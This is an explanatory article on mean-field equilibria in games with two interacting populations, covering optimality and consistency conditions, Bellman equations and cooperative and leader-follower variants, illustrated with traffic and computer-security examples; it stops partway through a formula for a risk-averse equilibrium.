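# Mean-Field Equilibrium with Two Interacting Populations: Definition and Consistency Conditions

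## What is a mean-field equilibrium, and what does a second population add?

A mean-field equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory for situations with very many decision-makers, such as drivers in a city, firms in an industry or people deciding how much to socialise during an epidemic. Each responds to the distribution of the others (how many are on which road, how many are infected), not to any particular one. The concept derives from the equilibrium that John Nash defined in 1950 and is meant for games with too many players for Nash's version to be manageable. With two populations, say cars and lorries, each decision-maker has two distributions to respond to.

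### From one driver to a hundred

When a driver crosses a town, her state is the stretch of road she is on, and her action is the road she picks at the next junction. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) models traffic this way and also includes in the state the number of time steps she must wait before she can move on. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A transition rule gives the probabilities of her next state, and a reward measures how well she is doing, here minus one for every step on which she has not yet arrived.

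If the problem has no fixed end, a plain sum of rewards may be infinite. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the driver maximises the expected value of

r(x_0, a_0) + γ r(x_1, a_1) + γ² r(x_2, a_2) + …

where x_t is her state and a_t her action at time t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of one today. A problem of this kind, with one decision-maker whose next state depends only on her present state and action, is a Markov decision process. Standard methods solve it, at least when the states and actions are few.

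With N drivers in the town, a driver's wait on each road depends on how many others are using it, so each driver's reward depends on everyone's policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per driver, such that no driver can raise her own expected reward by changing her policy alone. When the other N − 1 policies are fixed, the remaining driver faces an ordinary Markov decision process. At a Nash equilibrium, each driver's policy is optimal for the process she faces.

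Guo and Laurière prove that a game with finitely many states, actions and time steps always has at least one Nash equilibrium, but policies in the N-player game can be extremely large. Any driver's position may matter to any other, so a policy must specify what to do in every joint state, which is the full list of where everyone is. With 10 states and 100 drivers, there are 10^100 joint states. If the drivers are symmetric, so that only the number on each road matters, the count falls to about 4.3 trillion, but it rises to nearly 3 × 10^21 with 1,000 drivers.

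Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, add that it is implausible for players in a large game to follow the exact state of every rival, an objection that faster computers would not answer. Light and Weintraub (2020), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, raise both this objection and the computational one against Markov perfect equilibrium, the form of Nash equilibrium that economists normally use for games with changing states.

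### Replacing the crowd by a distribution

We can avoid this problem by letting the number of drivers, N, grow without limit. Here z_t(x) denotes the share of drivers in state x at time t, and the list of these shares, z_t, is the population distribution, or mean field. As N grows, each driver's contribution to the distribution, 1/N, shrinks to zero, so in the limit she cannot alter it by taking another road. Random variation also averages out. If each of 100 drivers independently has an even chance of being on the ring road, the share there has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With a million drivers, it is 0.05 points. In the limit, the distributions follow a predictable path z_0, z_1, z_2, ..., called the distribution flow, which a driver can take as given, like a timetable.

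She then doesn't need to observe the other drivers. Her policy can depend only on her own state and the time, so in the ten-state town it has ten entries per time step instead of 10^100. Every driver faces the same problem, so it is enough to study one, the representative agent.

The averaging works only if random shocks hit drivers independently. A snowstorm affects all of them at once, so the distribution stays random no matter how many drivers there are. Light and Weintraub assume there are no such common shocks, as is usual in the basic theory.

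### Two conditions and a fixed point

For one population, a mean-field equilibrium is a policy π together with a distribution flow z that satisfy two conditions. The optimality condition concerns the representative agent. Let V(x, π, z) be her expected discounted reward when she starts in state x and uses π while the flow is z. Then for every state x and every alternative policy π′,

V(x, π, z) ≥ V(x, π′, z).

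The flow z is the same on both sides, because one agent's deviation does not move it. The consistency condition concerns the population: z must be the flow that arises when everybody uses π. If P gives the probabilities of the next state, then at every time t and for every state x′,

z_{t+1}(x′) = Σ_x Σ_a z_t(x) π_t(a | x) P(x′ | x, a, z_t).

The right-hand side adds up the agents who land in x′ from each state under each action that π prescribes. Adlakha and Johari call this a consistency check: agents' optimal behaviour against a postulated distribution must generate that same distribution.

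The distribution flow determines which policies are best, and the policy determines the distribution flow. We can guess a flow z, find a best response to it, and compute the flow that results if everyone adopts that response. If the result is z again, then z is an equilibrium. In mathematical terms, an equilibrium is a fixed point of this procedure.

A one-time choice between two roads illustrates the mechanism without states or discounting. Suppose the motorway takes 20 + 40m minutes when a share m of drivers uses it, and a back road always takes 45. If drivers expect m = 0.2, they expect the motorway to take 28 minutes, so they all take it and m turns out to be 1. If they expect m = 1, they expect it to take 60 minutes, so they all avoid it and m turns out to be 0. If they expect m = 0.625, they expect both roads to take 45 minutes, so they are willing to take either one and the forecast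 can be correct.

At this point any choice of road is a best response, so optimality alone does not determine how many drivers take each road. Consistency requires that 62.5 per cent take the motorway, either because each driver takes it with probability 0.625 or because 62.5 per cent of them take it for certain. The example also shows that repeatedly replacing a guess with the best response to it need not lead to the equilibrium, since the guesses jump between 0 and 1 for ever.

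The equilibrium is also not the best outcome for the drivers as a group. Average travel time is lowest, at about 41 minutes, when 31 per cent use the motorway. But the motorway then takes 32.5 minutes, so anyone on the back road would gain by switching. Drivers who cooperated to minimise the average would be solving a different problem, called mean field control.

### Homogeneity, anonymity and a second kind of agent

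Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, traces the simplicity of the one-population theory to two assumptions. Homogeneity means that all agents share the same reward function and transition rule, though they may behave differently because they may be in different states. This allows one representative agent to stand for all of them. Anonymity means that the others affect an agent only through their distribution, so her reward and prospects would stay the same if any two of them swapped places. As a result, z can replace the list of individuals.

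Adding lorries breaks both homogeneity and anonymity. A lorry cannot use the narrow streets and its driver is paid by the delivery, so its transition rule and reward differ from a car's, which breaks homogeneity. A lorry also slows the traffic behind it more than a car does. If one lorry takes up the room of three cars, 100 cars put a load of 100 on a road, while 50 cars and 50 lorries put a load of 200 on it. The delay therefore can't be predicted from the number of vehicles alone, which breaks anonymity.

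Some models drop the assumption that agents are identical but keep them anonymous. *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (Huang, Malhamé and Caines, 2006) allows K classes of agent with different dynamics and different starting distributions. All classes have the same cost function, and each agent responds to an average over all the others, regardless of class.

When two groups have opposed interests, a single distribution that combines them is usually of little use to either. Ghosh and Aggarwal (2020), in *Model Free Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Stationary Mean field Equilibrium*, take the case of computer security, where defenders install firewalls and attackers look for poorly protected systems. A defender needs to know how many attackers are active, and an attacker needs to know how many systems are poorly protected. Buyers and sellers in a market also need separate distributions,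 because an additional seller lowers the price, an additional buyer raises it, and a lower price benefits only buyers.

The natural fix is to keep a separate distribution for each population, z_1 and z_2, and let every agent's reward and transitions depend on both. An equilibrium then consists of two policies, each optimal given both distributions, and two distributions, each produced by its own population's policy. Homogeneity and anonymity still hold within each population, so one representative agent per population is enough. The second population makes the feedback loop longer, because the defenders' best policy depends on what the attackers are doing, which depends on how well the defenders have protected themselves. Neither population's problem can be solved first unless influence runs in only one direction.

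Laurière points out that a game with several populations can be written as a game with one by making the population label a part of the state that never changes. A vehicle's state becomes "lorry, on the ring road" instead of "on the ring road". With finitely many agents the two games differ slightly, because the original has a fixed number of lorries, whereas drawing labels at random gives that number only on average. As the number of agents goes to infinity, the shares become exact and the difference disappears. The two-population equilibrium is therefore the familiar fixed point on a larger state space, and results for one population carry over whenever the enlarged game meets their assumptions.

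Więcek and Altman (2014), in *Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards*, prove that equilibria exist when agents care about their long-run average reward, provided that an agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that she eventually leaves for good. A pooled game of cars and lorries violates this condition because no policy turns a car into a lorry, which is one reason to treat the populations separately. Doing so is also convenient, since each population can then have its own reward, transition rule and, if needed, set of states, as in Więcek's (2023) *Multiple-Population Discrete-Time Mean Field Games with Discounted and Total Payoffs*. He allows any finite number of populations, though he expects the mean-field limit to simplify the problem much only when that number is small.

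### Where the theory came from

One of the first examples was Wardrop's 1952 model of route choice, in which no single driver affects the traffic. Więcek and Altman note that this model already allowed several classes of driver, one for each origin-destination pair. In *A short course on Mean field games*, Cardaliaguet (2021) credits Aumann, and after him Schmeidler and Mas-Colell, with the general theory of games among a continuum of players. These were one-shot games, in which no player's state changes.

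Jovanovic and Rosenthal (1986) added time in *Anonymous Sequential Games*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1988. Each agent has a state that evolves and rewards that depend on the distribution of states and actions across society. They defined an equilibrium as a single distribution over state-action pairs in which almost every agent acts optimally. This distribution implies the policy, which is the fraction of agents in each state who take each action. According to Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), who later allowed for common shocks, Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution evolves without randomness.

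The name came from mathematics some twenty years later. In *Jeux à champ moyen. I*, Lasry and Lions (2006) began with Nash equilibria among N players and derived the limiting equations as N goes to infinity. Their survey *Mean field games* (2007) explains the term by analogy with statistical mechanics, where physicists replace the individual interactions of many particles with their average effect. Huang, Malhamé and Caines reached the same idea independently and called it the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Their formulation is close to the modern one. One map takes distributions to best responses, another takes policies to the distributions they induce, and a solution is a fixed point of the two maps applied in succession. They already allowed K classes of agent, so the extension to several populations is about as old as the continuous-time theory.

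Both groups worked in continuous time, with states that drift and diffuse. Models with several populations came later for agents who move between finitely many states at discrete steps, as Jovanovic and Rosenthal's could. Ghosh and Aggarwal defined an equilibrium for two types of agent in this setting in 2020, although Więcek wrote in 2023 that he knew of no discrete-time paper on several populations.

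## How is the equilibrium defined for two populations?

A game with two populations consists of two Markov decision processes that depend on the same pair of distributions. For each population j = 1, 2, the modeller specifies:

- a set of states X_j and a set of actions A_j;
- a reward r^j(x, a, z_1, z_2), which an agent receives for taking action a in state x when the distributions are z_1 and z_2;
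- a transition rule P^j(x′ | x, a, z_1, z_2), the probability that this agent's next state is x′;
- a discount factor γ_j between 0 and 1;
- an initial distribution z_{j,0}.

The populations need not share any of these. Ghosh and Aggarwal use one discount factor for all populations, whereas Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms*, give each population its own.

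The relative size of the populations is not on the list. Ghosh and Aggarwal obtain z_j by counting the agents of type j in each state, dividing by the number of agents of type j, and letting that number go to infinity. Each z_j therefore sums to one, whether there are ten cars per lorry or one car per lorry. If relative size matters, the modeller has to include it in r^j and P^j.

Suppose a motorway trip takes 20 + 40(p_1 m_1 + 3 p_2 m_2) minutes, where p_1 and p_2 are the shares of cars and lorries among all vehicles, m_1 and m_2 are the fractions of each that use the motorway, and the factor of 3 reflects the room a lorry takes up. If half the cars and half the lorries use the motorway, the trip takes 44 minutes when a tenth of the vehicles are lorries and 60 minutes when half of them are. If the alternative is a back road that always takes 45 minutes, the motorway is faster in the first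 case and the back road in the second, even though m_1 and m_2 are the same.

### Rewards, transitions or both

Populations can influence each other through rewards, through transitions, or through both. Ghosh and Aggarwal's general model allows both. Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, allow only rewards to depend on the distributions. In their predator-prey example, an agent of population i who is at x and takes action a receives

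r^i(x, a, z) = b^i(x, a) + h^i(x, z_i) + Σ_{k≠i} z_k(x) c^{ik}(x).

The term b^i is the agent's private reward, and h^i is the effect of her own population. The sum adds the effect of every other population in proportion to its presence at x. The coefficients satisfy c^{ik} = −c^{ki}, so prey raise the predators' reward at the same rate as predators lower the prey's. Predators affect prey only through this reward. If they could also move prey to a "dead" state, with a probability that rises with the number of predators nearby, the populations would interact through transitions too.

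When only rewards depend on the distributions, π^1 and z_{1,0} determine the whole flow z_1, whatever population 2 does. When transitions also depend on them, we have to compute the two flows together, one time step at a time.

Rewards and transitions may also depend on other agents' actions, as well as their states. Więcek's model therefore uses the joint distribution of states and actions. Ghosh and Aggarwal treat this case as an extension, in which they add a distribution of actions v_j for each population and require it to match the policy: v_{j,t}(a) = Σ_x z_{j,t}(x) π^j_t(a | x).

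### The definition

Let V^j(x, π^j, z_1, z_2) be the expected reward, discounted by γ_j, of a representative agent of population j who starts in state x and uses the policy π^j. Her reward at time t depends on both distributions at that time, z_{1,t} and z_{2,t}. Ghosh and Aggarwal call a profile (π^1, π^2, z_1, z_2) a multi-agent mean-field equilibrium (MMFE) if it satisfies two conditions for j = 1 and j = 2.

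**Optimality.** For every state x in X_j and every alternative policy π′,

V^j(x, π^j, z_1, z_2) ≥ V^j(x, π′, z_1, z_2).

No agent can gain by changing her own policy while both flows stay as they are.

**Consistency.** For every time t and every state x′ in X_j,

z_{j,t+1}(x′) = Σ_x Σ_a z_{j,t}(x) π^j_t(a | x) P^j(x′ | x, a, z_{1,t}, z_{2,t}).

Each flow is the one that arises when everybody in population j uses π^j.

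These formulas simplify the original notation in two harmless ways. Ghosh and Aggarwal include the other population's policy as an argument of V^j, but that policy affects the agent only through the other population's distribution, which is already an argument. They also let a policy depend on the current distributions. Once the pair of flows is fixed, the distributions at time t are known, so a policy that depends only on the agent's state and the time can prescribe the same actions.

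### The same definition in other notations

Laurière defines the equilibrium for any number K of populations, in continuous time and with costs in place of rewards. It is a collection of controls and flows (α̂^k, μ̂^k), one pair for each population k. Writing μ̂ for the list of all K flows, he requires

J^k(α̂^k, μ̂) ≤ J^k(α^k, μ̂) for every k and every alternative control α^k,

and that μ̂^k_t be the law of X^k_t at every time t.

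A control is a policy, J^k is the expected cost, and the law of X^k_t is the probability distribution of a representative agent's state at time t. The inequality is reversed because agents minimise costs. The condition on laws is the consistency condition, because in an infinite population with independent shocks the share of agents in a state equals the probability that a representative agent is in that state. The forward equation above computes this probability in discrete time.

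Laurière's J^k is an average over the agent's random starting state, whereas V^j must be maximal from every starting state. A policy that is optimal from every state is also optimal on average, and a policy that does worse than it could from a state where part of the population starts does not maximize the average. The two definitions can therefore differ only in what they require from starting states that nobody occupies. Ghosh and Aggarwal switch to the average for computation because checking every starting state is difficult.

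Jeloka, Ganguly and Tsiotras (2026), in *Beyond Nominal Equilibria*, put the definition in one line by using two operators. Write π for the pair of policies and z for the pair of flows. BestResponse(z) is the set of all pairs of policies in which each policy maximises its own population's expected reward given z. Propagate(π) is the pair of flows that the policies produce from the initial distributions. An equilibrium is then a pair (π, z) with

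π ∈ BestResponse(z) and z = Propagate(π).

The first relation is membership in a set because several policies may be equally good, as when both roads take 45 minutes. The second is an equality because the policies and initial distributions determine the flows uniquely. Writing out BestResponse for two populations gives the two optimality inequalities, and writing out Propagate gives the two forward equations. Jeloka and colleagues work with a finite horizon and let only rewards depend on the distributions, so their Propagate splits into a separate operator for each population. With Ghosh and Aggarwal's transitions, Propagate does not split, but the line above stays the same.

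Substituting the second relation into the first leaves a condition on policies alone, π ∈ BestResponse(Propagate(π)). Guo and Laurière give both versions for one population and treat them as equivalent. For several populations, Perolat and colleagues define an equilibrium as a set of policies with zero exploitability. With two populations, exploitability is

φ(π) = Σ_j [max_{π′} J^j(π′, z^π) − J^j(π^j, z^π)],

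where J^j is now an expected reward and z^π = Propagate(π). Neither bracket can be negative, since an agent can always keep the policy she has. The sum is therefore zero exactly when both policies are best responses to the flows that they generate.

The equilibrium's name varies more between papers than its definition. Jeloka and colleagues call it MP-MFE, for multi-population mean-field equilibrium, and credit the idea to Huang, Malhamé and Caines. Aydın and Başar call it MFE, but they use the word "optimal" for both conditions, which can confuse a reader. Vyas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-type random game dynamics*, use MT-MFE for games in which each agent acts once and has no state. In these games, the relevant distribution is over actions and is the same as the population's policy, so consistency holds automatically and only optimality needs to be checked.

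### An agent's own population counts too

In both Ghosh and Aggarwal's paper and Aydın and Başar's, the reward (or cost) and the transition rule of population j depend on all the distributions, including its own, z_j. Cars, for example, respond to the distribution of cars as well as that of lorries. Ghosh and Aggarwal's wording can suggest that each population responds only to the other, since they describe each type's policy as optimal given the policy of the other type. Aydın and Başar state outright in their abstract that each population interacts only with the distributions of the others, although their definition includes the population's own distribution.

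*Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games and Mean Field Type Control Problems* (2019), which treats two populations in continuous time, states that each agent competes with all the others, including those in its own population. Members of a population have the same cost function and dynamics, but they do not cooperate. For example, a car driver competes with other car drivers as well as with lorry drivers, because both hold her up.

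Ghosh and Aggarwal's model of computer security illustrates this. A defender's state x runs from 0 (secure) to 1 (vulnerable), and in their simulation her reward at each step includes the penalty

0.1 · x · max(mean of z_1 − mean of z_2, 0),

where z_1 describes the defenders and z_2 the attackers, whose power is greater the lower their state. If the means are 0.6 and 0.4, a defender at x = 0.5 loses 0.01. If the other defenders protect themselves until their mean falls to 0.4, her penalty disappears, although no attacker has done anything differently.

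A modeller may still leave out an agent's own population. In Laurière's worked example, an agent of population k is penalized for being far from a weighted sum of the populations' means, and the weight w_{k,ℓ} measures the effect of population ℓ on her. If w_{1,1} = 0, the penalty for agents of population 1 does not depend on their own population's mean. The flow z_1 is still part of the equilibrium, because population 2 may respond to it.

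The two-player reading describes a different problem, in which the members of each population cooperate to minimise a common cost. The solution is then a Nash equilibrium between the two groups, which Laurière discusses under the name mean field type games. Each group accounts for how its policy changes its own distribution, which a single driver has no reason to do.

### One population with a fixed label

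Laurière's reduction to a single population, in which each agent carries a label that never changes, is short enough to write out. Take shares p_1 and p_2, both positive and adding up to one. An agent's new state is a pair (j, x), and the distribution over these pairs is

m_t(j, x) = p_j z_{j,t}(x).

Dividing by p_j recovers z_j, so the new game can use the old rewards. An agent in state (j, x) who takes action a receives r^j(x, a, z_1, z_2) and moves to (j, x′) with probability P^j(x′ | x, a, z_1, z_2). Her label j never changes. A single policy π(a | j, x) now contains both π^1 and π^2.

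In the enlarged game, an agent always keeps its initial label, so it faces the same decision problem as in the two-population game and the same policies are optimal. The forward equation for m is the forward equation for z_j with both sides multiplied by p_j, so the same flows are consistent. The equilibria of the enlarged game that start from the shares p_1 and p_2 are therefore exactly the two-population equilibria.

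Tracking agents with a joint distribution over types and states avoids a separate proof for each number of populations. Elokda, Censi and Bolognani (2021) take this approach in *Dynamic population games*. They first show that transitions preserve the total mass of each type. A single fixed-point argument then gives a stationary equilibrium for any finite number of types, as long as states and actions are finite and rewards and transitions are continuous.

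Other theorems need more caution. Lacker and Soret (2022), in *A label-state formulation of stochastic graphon games and approximate equilibria*, also add the label to the state, but their labels range over a continuum from 0 to 1, and the strength of interaction depends on both agents' labels. They prove that the result is a mean field game, but find that most existing theorems do not apply to it, because the strength of interaction can jump as the label changes and the label has no noise. Many proofs rely on continuity and on noise in every part of the state. With only two labels the jumps are harmless, since a function on two separate points cannot be discontinuous, but the label still has no noise. In discrete time, the corresponding problem is that some states are unreachable, which rules out Więcek and Altman's theorem. A theorem that assumes one discount factor also does not cover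 two populations with different ones.

The label form also makes the population shares easy to overlook, because they are now part of the initial distribution m_0 rather than separate parameters of the game. This matters most for stationary equilibria, where, as Aydın and Başar note, one does not normally fix the initial distribution. The enlarged game then allows both a fleet with 10 per cent lorries and one with 50 per cent, and each can have its own equilibrium. The enlarged game can thus have infinitely many stationary equilibria even if each fleet has only one. Elokda and colleagues avoid this by fixing the mass of each type in advance.

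The effects of each population on the other are also harder to see, because r^1 and r^2 become a single function of a single distribution. No information is lost as long as that function can still depend on the labels in m. Some models ignore the labels and count all agents together. Vyas and colleagues let payoffs depend only on the fraction of all agents choosing each action, though they say their analysis extends to the general case. *Cournot-Nash equilibrium and optimal transport in a dynamic setting* (2020) also combines all actions into one distribution, and notes that separating them by population would require a different analysis.

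Adding up is acceptable in some applications but not in others. In Light and Weintraub's model of capacity competition, the price depends only on total capacity, so it does not matter which kind of firm owns a given unit. But adding up cars and lorries on the motorway would give the wrong travel times.

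## What does optimality require of each agent?

A car driver considering another route compares her options under the same traffic conditions. If she switches from the ring road to the motorway, she changes her own state and the delays she will meet, but in a continuum the share of cars on each road does not change. The lorry drivers therefore have nothing to react to, so z_2 does not change either.

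The lack of any reaction to a deviation matters because policies may depend on the distributions, as Ghosh and Aggarwal allow. With finitely many players, the others can use such policies to punish a deviation, since they see the changed counts and adjust. In a continuum, one agent's deviation doesn't change the distributions, so the threat of punishment cannot keep her to a policy she would rather abandon. For the same reason, Bensoussan, Huang and Laurière (2018), in *Mean Field Control and Mean Field Game Models with Several Populations*, treat both distributions as fixed parameters in the selfish case and look only for policies that depend on the agent's own state.

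Agents still have a large effect together. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) gives the example of people who fish from the same stock. No single person noticeably reduces the stock or can save it by fishing less, but together they can ruin it. A mean-field equilibrium reproduces this tragedy of the commons because each agent correctly treats the stock as beyond her influence.

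### The Bellman equation

With both flows fixed, an agent of population j faces a Markov decision process whose rewards and transitions vary over time in a way she can foresee. Let V^j_t(x) be the highest expected reward, discounted back to time t, that she can obtain from time t onwards if she is then in state x. Her action at time t brings a reward at once and determines the probabilities of her next state. It affects her future in no other way, because the flows do not depend on it. Therefore

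V^j_t(x) = max_a [ r^j(x, a, z_{1,t}, z_{2,t}) + γ_j Σ_{x′} P^j(x′ | x, a, z_{1,t}, z_{2,t}) V^j_{t+1}(x′) ].

This is the Bellman equation, and each population has its own. A policy π^j satisfies the optimality condition if, in every state and at every time, it gives positive probability only to actions that attain the maximum. If several actions tie, the agent may mix them in any proportions.

If the game has a last step, we can solve the equation backwards from there. If it has no last step but the distributions are constant, V^j is the same at all times, and we can find it by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. Ghosh and Aggarwal write the equation for constant distributions and a given policy, averaging over the policy's actions instead of taking the maximum. Their version gives the value of that policy, whether or not it is optimal.

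As an illustration, suppose that a defender's computer is either secure or vulnerable and that γ_1 = 0.9. It costs her 0.1 per step to keep a secure computer secure. If she neglects it, it is vulnerable at the next step. A vulnerable computer costs her ℓ per step, and for a further 0.5 she can repair it, which makes it secure at the next step. The loss ℓ may depend on how many attackers are active and on how many other defenders are vulnerable, but once z_1 and z_2 are fixed it is just a number. Take constant flows for which ℓ = 1, and write S and U for the values of the secure and the vulnerable state:

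S = max(−0.1 + 0.9 S, 0.9 U),
U = max(−1.5 + 0.9 S, −1 + 0.9 U).

The solution is S = −1 and U = −2.4. In the secure state, maintenance gives −0.1 − 0.9 = −1, while neglect gives −2.16. In the vulnerable state, repair gives −1.5 − 0.9 = −2.4, while waiting gives −3.16. Her best policy is therefore to maintain a secure computer and repair a vulnerable one. If few attackers are active and ℓ is only 0.04, the solution is S = −0.36 and U = −0.4, and her best policy is to neither maintain nor repair.

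### The other population's policy drops out

This calculation does not use the attackers' policy. If half of the attackers are active at every step, ℓ is the same whether the same half is always active or each attacker tosses a coin. The policy π^k in Ghosh and Aggarwal's inequality is therefore redundant. Their name for it, "reaction policy", is also misleading, because the attackers do not react to one defender's deviation.

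Ghosh and Aggarwal remove π^k from the value function, arguing that the distributions are constant in a stationary equilibrium. But rewards and transitions at time t depend on z_{1,t} and z_{2,t}, so the flows only need to be fixed, even if the distributions change from one step to the next.

They bring π^k back for games in which rewards also depend on other agents' actions, because the distribution of states is then not enough. For example, half the attackers may be in the state "armed" at a given step, but a defender's loss depends on whether they strike or wait. If we also fix the distributions of actions, v_1 and v_2, we no longer need the policy, because v_2 contains everything about the attackers' choices that affects the defender.

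The optimality condition thus splits into two separate decision problems. Given both flows, we can find the defenders' best policy without knowing the attackers' best policy, and vice versa. The populations are still linked, because each equilibrium policy produces a distribution that the other population responds to. This link appears in the forward equations, not in the optimality condition.

This is why z_1 and z_2 must stay the same on both sides of the inequality. If z_1 changed with the defender's alternative policy, we would be considering every defender switching at once, and we would find the best policy for the defenders as a group.

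### Optimal from every state, or on average

Instead of checking every starting state, the learning algorithm of Ghosh and Aggarwal maximises an average over the population:

J^j = Σ_x z_j(x) V^j(x, π^j, z_1, z_2).

The averaged test can miss suboptimal behaviour in a state that no agent occupies. In the defender example with ℓ = 1, suppose that all defenders start secure and maintain their computers, so that nobody is ever vulnerable. The policy "maintain a secure computer, but never repair a vulnerable one" then has an average value of −1, which is the best possible, because the vulnerable state has weight zero. But from the vulnerable state, this policy yields −1 at every step forever, for a total of −10, whereas repair would give −2.4, so the policy fails the definition even though it passes the averaged test.

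The algorithm is a policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises J^j. It draws starting states from z_j and weights each state by how often an agent visits it, so unvisited states have no effect on the adjustment. This matters less in practice because Ghosh and Aggarwal use policies that give every action some positive probability. Some defenders would then occasionally neglect their computers, and the algorithm would learn about the vulnerable state slowly.

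An error in an empty state doesn't affect the distributions. If we replace "never repair" with "repair", every defender still stays secure, so the flows don't change and the corrected policy satisfies the full definition. Jeloka and colleagues use this fact when they reconstruct a policy from the shares of agents who take each action in each state, and let the policy be arbitrary wherever the share is zero. The error matters only if something outside the model, such as a faulty update, makes a computer vulnerable, because its owner's policy is then never to repair it.

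### Selfish and cooperating agents

So far each agent has cared only about her own reward. Bensoussan and colleagues consider this case alongside three others, which differ in whether agents cooperate within each population and whether the two populations cooperate with each other. They work in continuous time, with costs instead of rewards, and assume that the populations are the same size and that agents cooperate within both populations or within neither. In their names for the cases, "game" means that the members of a population compete and "control" means that they cooperate, while "Nash" means that the populations compete and "common" means that they cooperate.

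They illustrate the differences with a model of crowds by Lachapelle and Wolfram. Agents move through space, pay half the square of their speed, and dislike company. Let m_1(x) and m_2(x) be the densities of the two populations at point x, the continuous counterparts of z_1 and z_2. An agent of population 1 at x pays

m_1(x) + λ m_2(x)

per unit of time, where λ > 0 measures how much she minds the other population relative to her own. An agent of population 2 pays m_2(x) + λ m_1(x). For selfish agents, the continuous-time Bellman equation of population 1 is

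−∂u_1/∂t − (σ²/2) Δu_1 = −|∇u_1|²/2 + m_1 + λ m_2,

where u_1(x, t) is the lowest expected cost from x onwards and σ is the strength of the random disturbances to her movement. The four problems differ only in the crowding term at the end:

| | Populations compete | Populations cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Members of a population compete | m_1 + λm_2 (Nash mean field game) | m_1 + λm_2 (common mean field game) |
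| Members of a population cooperate | 2m_1 + λm_2 (Nash mean field control) | 2(m_1 + λm_2) (common mean field control) |

The factors of two come from the crowding costs that an agent imposes on other members of her population. A selfish agent who moves to x counts only her own crowding cost there, m_1 + λm_2. If population 1 cooperates internally, it minimises a total that includes the crowding cost of all its members, the integral of m_1(m_1 + λm_2). One more member at x still bears m_1 + λm_2, but she also adds 1 to the cost of each of the m_1 members already there. The sum is 2m_1 + λm_2, which is the derivative of m_1² + λm_1m_2 with respect to m_1. The term λm_2 is not doubled because population 1's total excludes the costs its members impose on population 2.

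If the two populations minimise their joint cost, the crowding term also includes the λ that the new arrival adds to the cost of each of the m_2 agents of population 2 at x. This adds a further λm_2, so the term becomes 2m_1 + 2λm_2. With m_1 = 0.3, m_2 = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the crowding term is 0.4 for selfish agents, 0.7 when each population cooperates internally and 0.8 when everyone cooperates. In the cooperative cases, u_1 measures how much an additional agent at x adds to the cost of the group, rather than one agent's own cost.

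The motorway example has the same structure. A selfish driver compares 20 + 40m minutes with 45, whereas a planner compares 20 + 80m with 45, because each additional driver also delays those already there by a total of 40m minutes. Average travel time is therefore lowest at m = 0.3125, half the equilibrium share.

The upper row of the table has the same term twice because cooperation between the populations has no effect when every agent takes both distributions as fixed. Minimising the sum of two costs that don't affect each other is the same as minimising each of them. Bensoussan and colleagues compare the common mean field game to a contest between couples, with one partner from each population. The partners want to help each other, but each is a negligible part of the distribution that affects the other's cost.

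The term 2m_1 + λm_2 holds only if policies depend on the agent's own state alone. If population 2's policy may instead respond to both distributions, population 1, acting as a bloc, must account for how its changes to m_1 affect population 2's behavior. Bensoussan and colleagues show that in general it is then not enough to follow the distributions along one path. They need "master equations", whose unknowns are functions defined over every possible pair of distributions. The selfish game avoids this difficulty because no single agent can move a distribution.

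Actual populations may lie between these cases, and Dayanıklı and Laurière study two kinds of mixture. In the first, one population cooperates and the other is selfish, a case Bensoussan and colleagues exclude. In the second, each agent is partly altruistic. She puts weight s on her cost when the crowd is fixed and 1 − s on her cost when the crowd copies her. For the crowding cost of a single population, the term becomes (2 − s)m, which rises from m for a fully selfish agent to 2m for a fully altruistic one.

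### Simultaneous moves and leaders

In their introduction, Ghosh and Aggarwal describe computer security as a game between leaders and followers, in which the defenders move first. They write that solving such a game requires finding the followers' equilibrium for every policy of the leaders, and then the leaders' equilibrium given those responses. In the model they solve, however, all agents choose at the same time, without seeing what the others have chosen, although parts of the notation still refer to leaders and followers.

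The order of moves matters a great deal when the leader is large. Suppose a road authority wants to minimise the average travel time and can charge a toll on the motorway, which drivers regard as equivalent to τ extra minutes. Drivers are indifferent between the roads when 20 + 40m + τ = 45, so m = (25 − τ)/40. If the authority moves first and anticipates this response, it chooses τ = 12.5, which lowers m to the planner's 0.3125. If it instead takes m as fixed at 0.625, as in a simultaneous equilibrium, it sees no benefit in any toll, because a toll then changes nobody's travel time.

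The order of moves seems to matter much less when the leaders are a continuum of selfish agents. A single defender who moves first cannot change z_1, so she cannot change the attackers' response to it. She takes both distributions as fixed, just as she would if everyone moved at the same time. This conclusion depends on the attackers responding to the distribution of defenders. If an attacker could inspect a particular defender's firewall before choosing a target, the defender's choice would affect how attackers treat her, and the model would have to include that effect in her transitions or rewards.

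Leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games, therefore usually involve a leader that has influence as an individual. Laurière groups them with other models that have a more influential player, separately from games with several populations, for this reason. A government that sets security rules for all defenders would be such a leader, and so would the defenders if they committed to a joint policy.

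### When the forecast may be wrong

The optimality condition assumes that an agent knows both flows. Jeloka and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, under which she trusts the forecast for her own population but guards against errors in the forecast for other populations. They motivate it with a market in which AI traders cannot observe or predict how human investors will be distributed.

Take population 1 and a forecast z = (z_1, z_2). For a number ε between 0 and 1, let W_1(z, ε) be the set of all flows ẑ_2 that satisfy three requirements:

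- ẑ_2 starts from the same initial distribution as z_2;
- at every step, some policy of population 2 leads from ẑ_{2,t} to ẑ_{2,t+1};
- at every time, ½ Σ_x |ẑ_{2,t}(x) − z_{2,t}(x)| ≤ ε, so that at most a share ε of population 2 is somewhere other than forecast.

In a risk-averse equilibrium, the policy π^1 maximises the worst case over this set,

min over ẑ_2 in W_1(z, ε) of E[ Σ_t r^1(x_t, z_{1,t}, ẑ_{2,t}) ],

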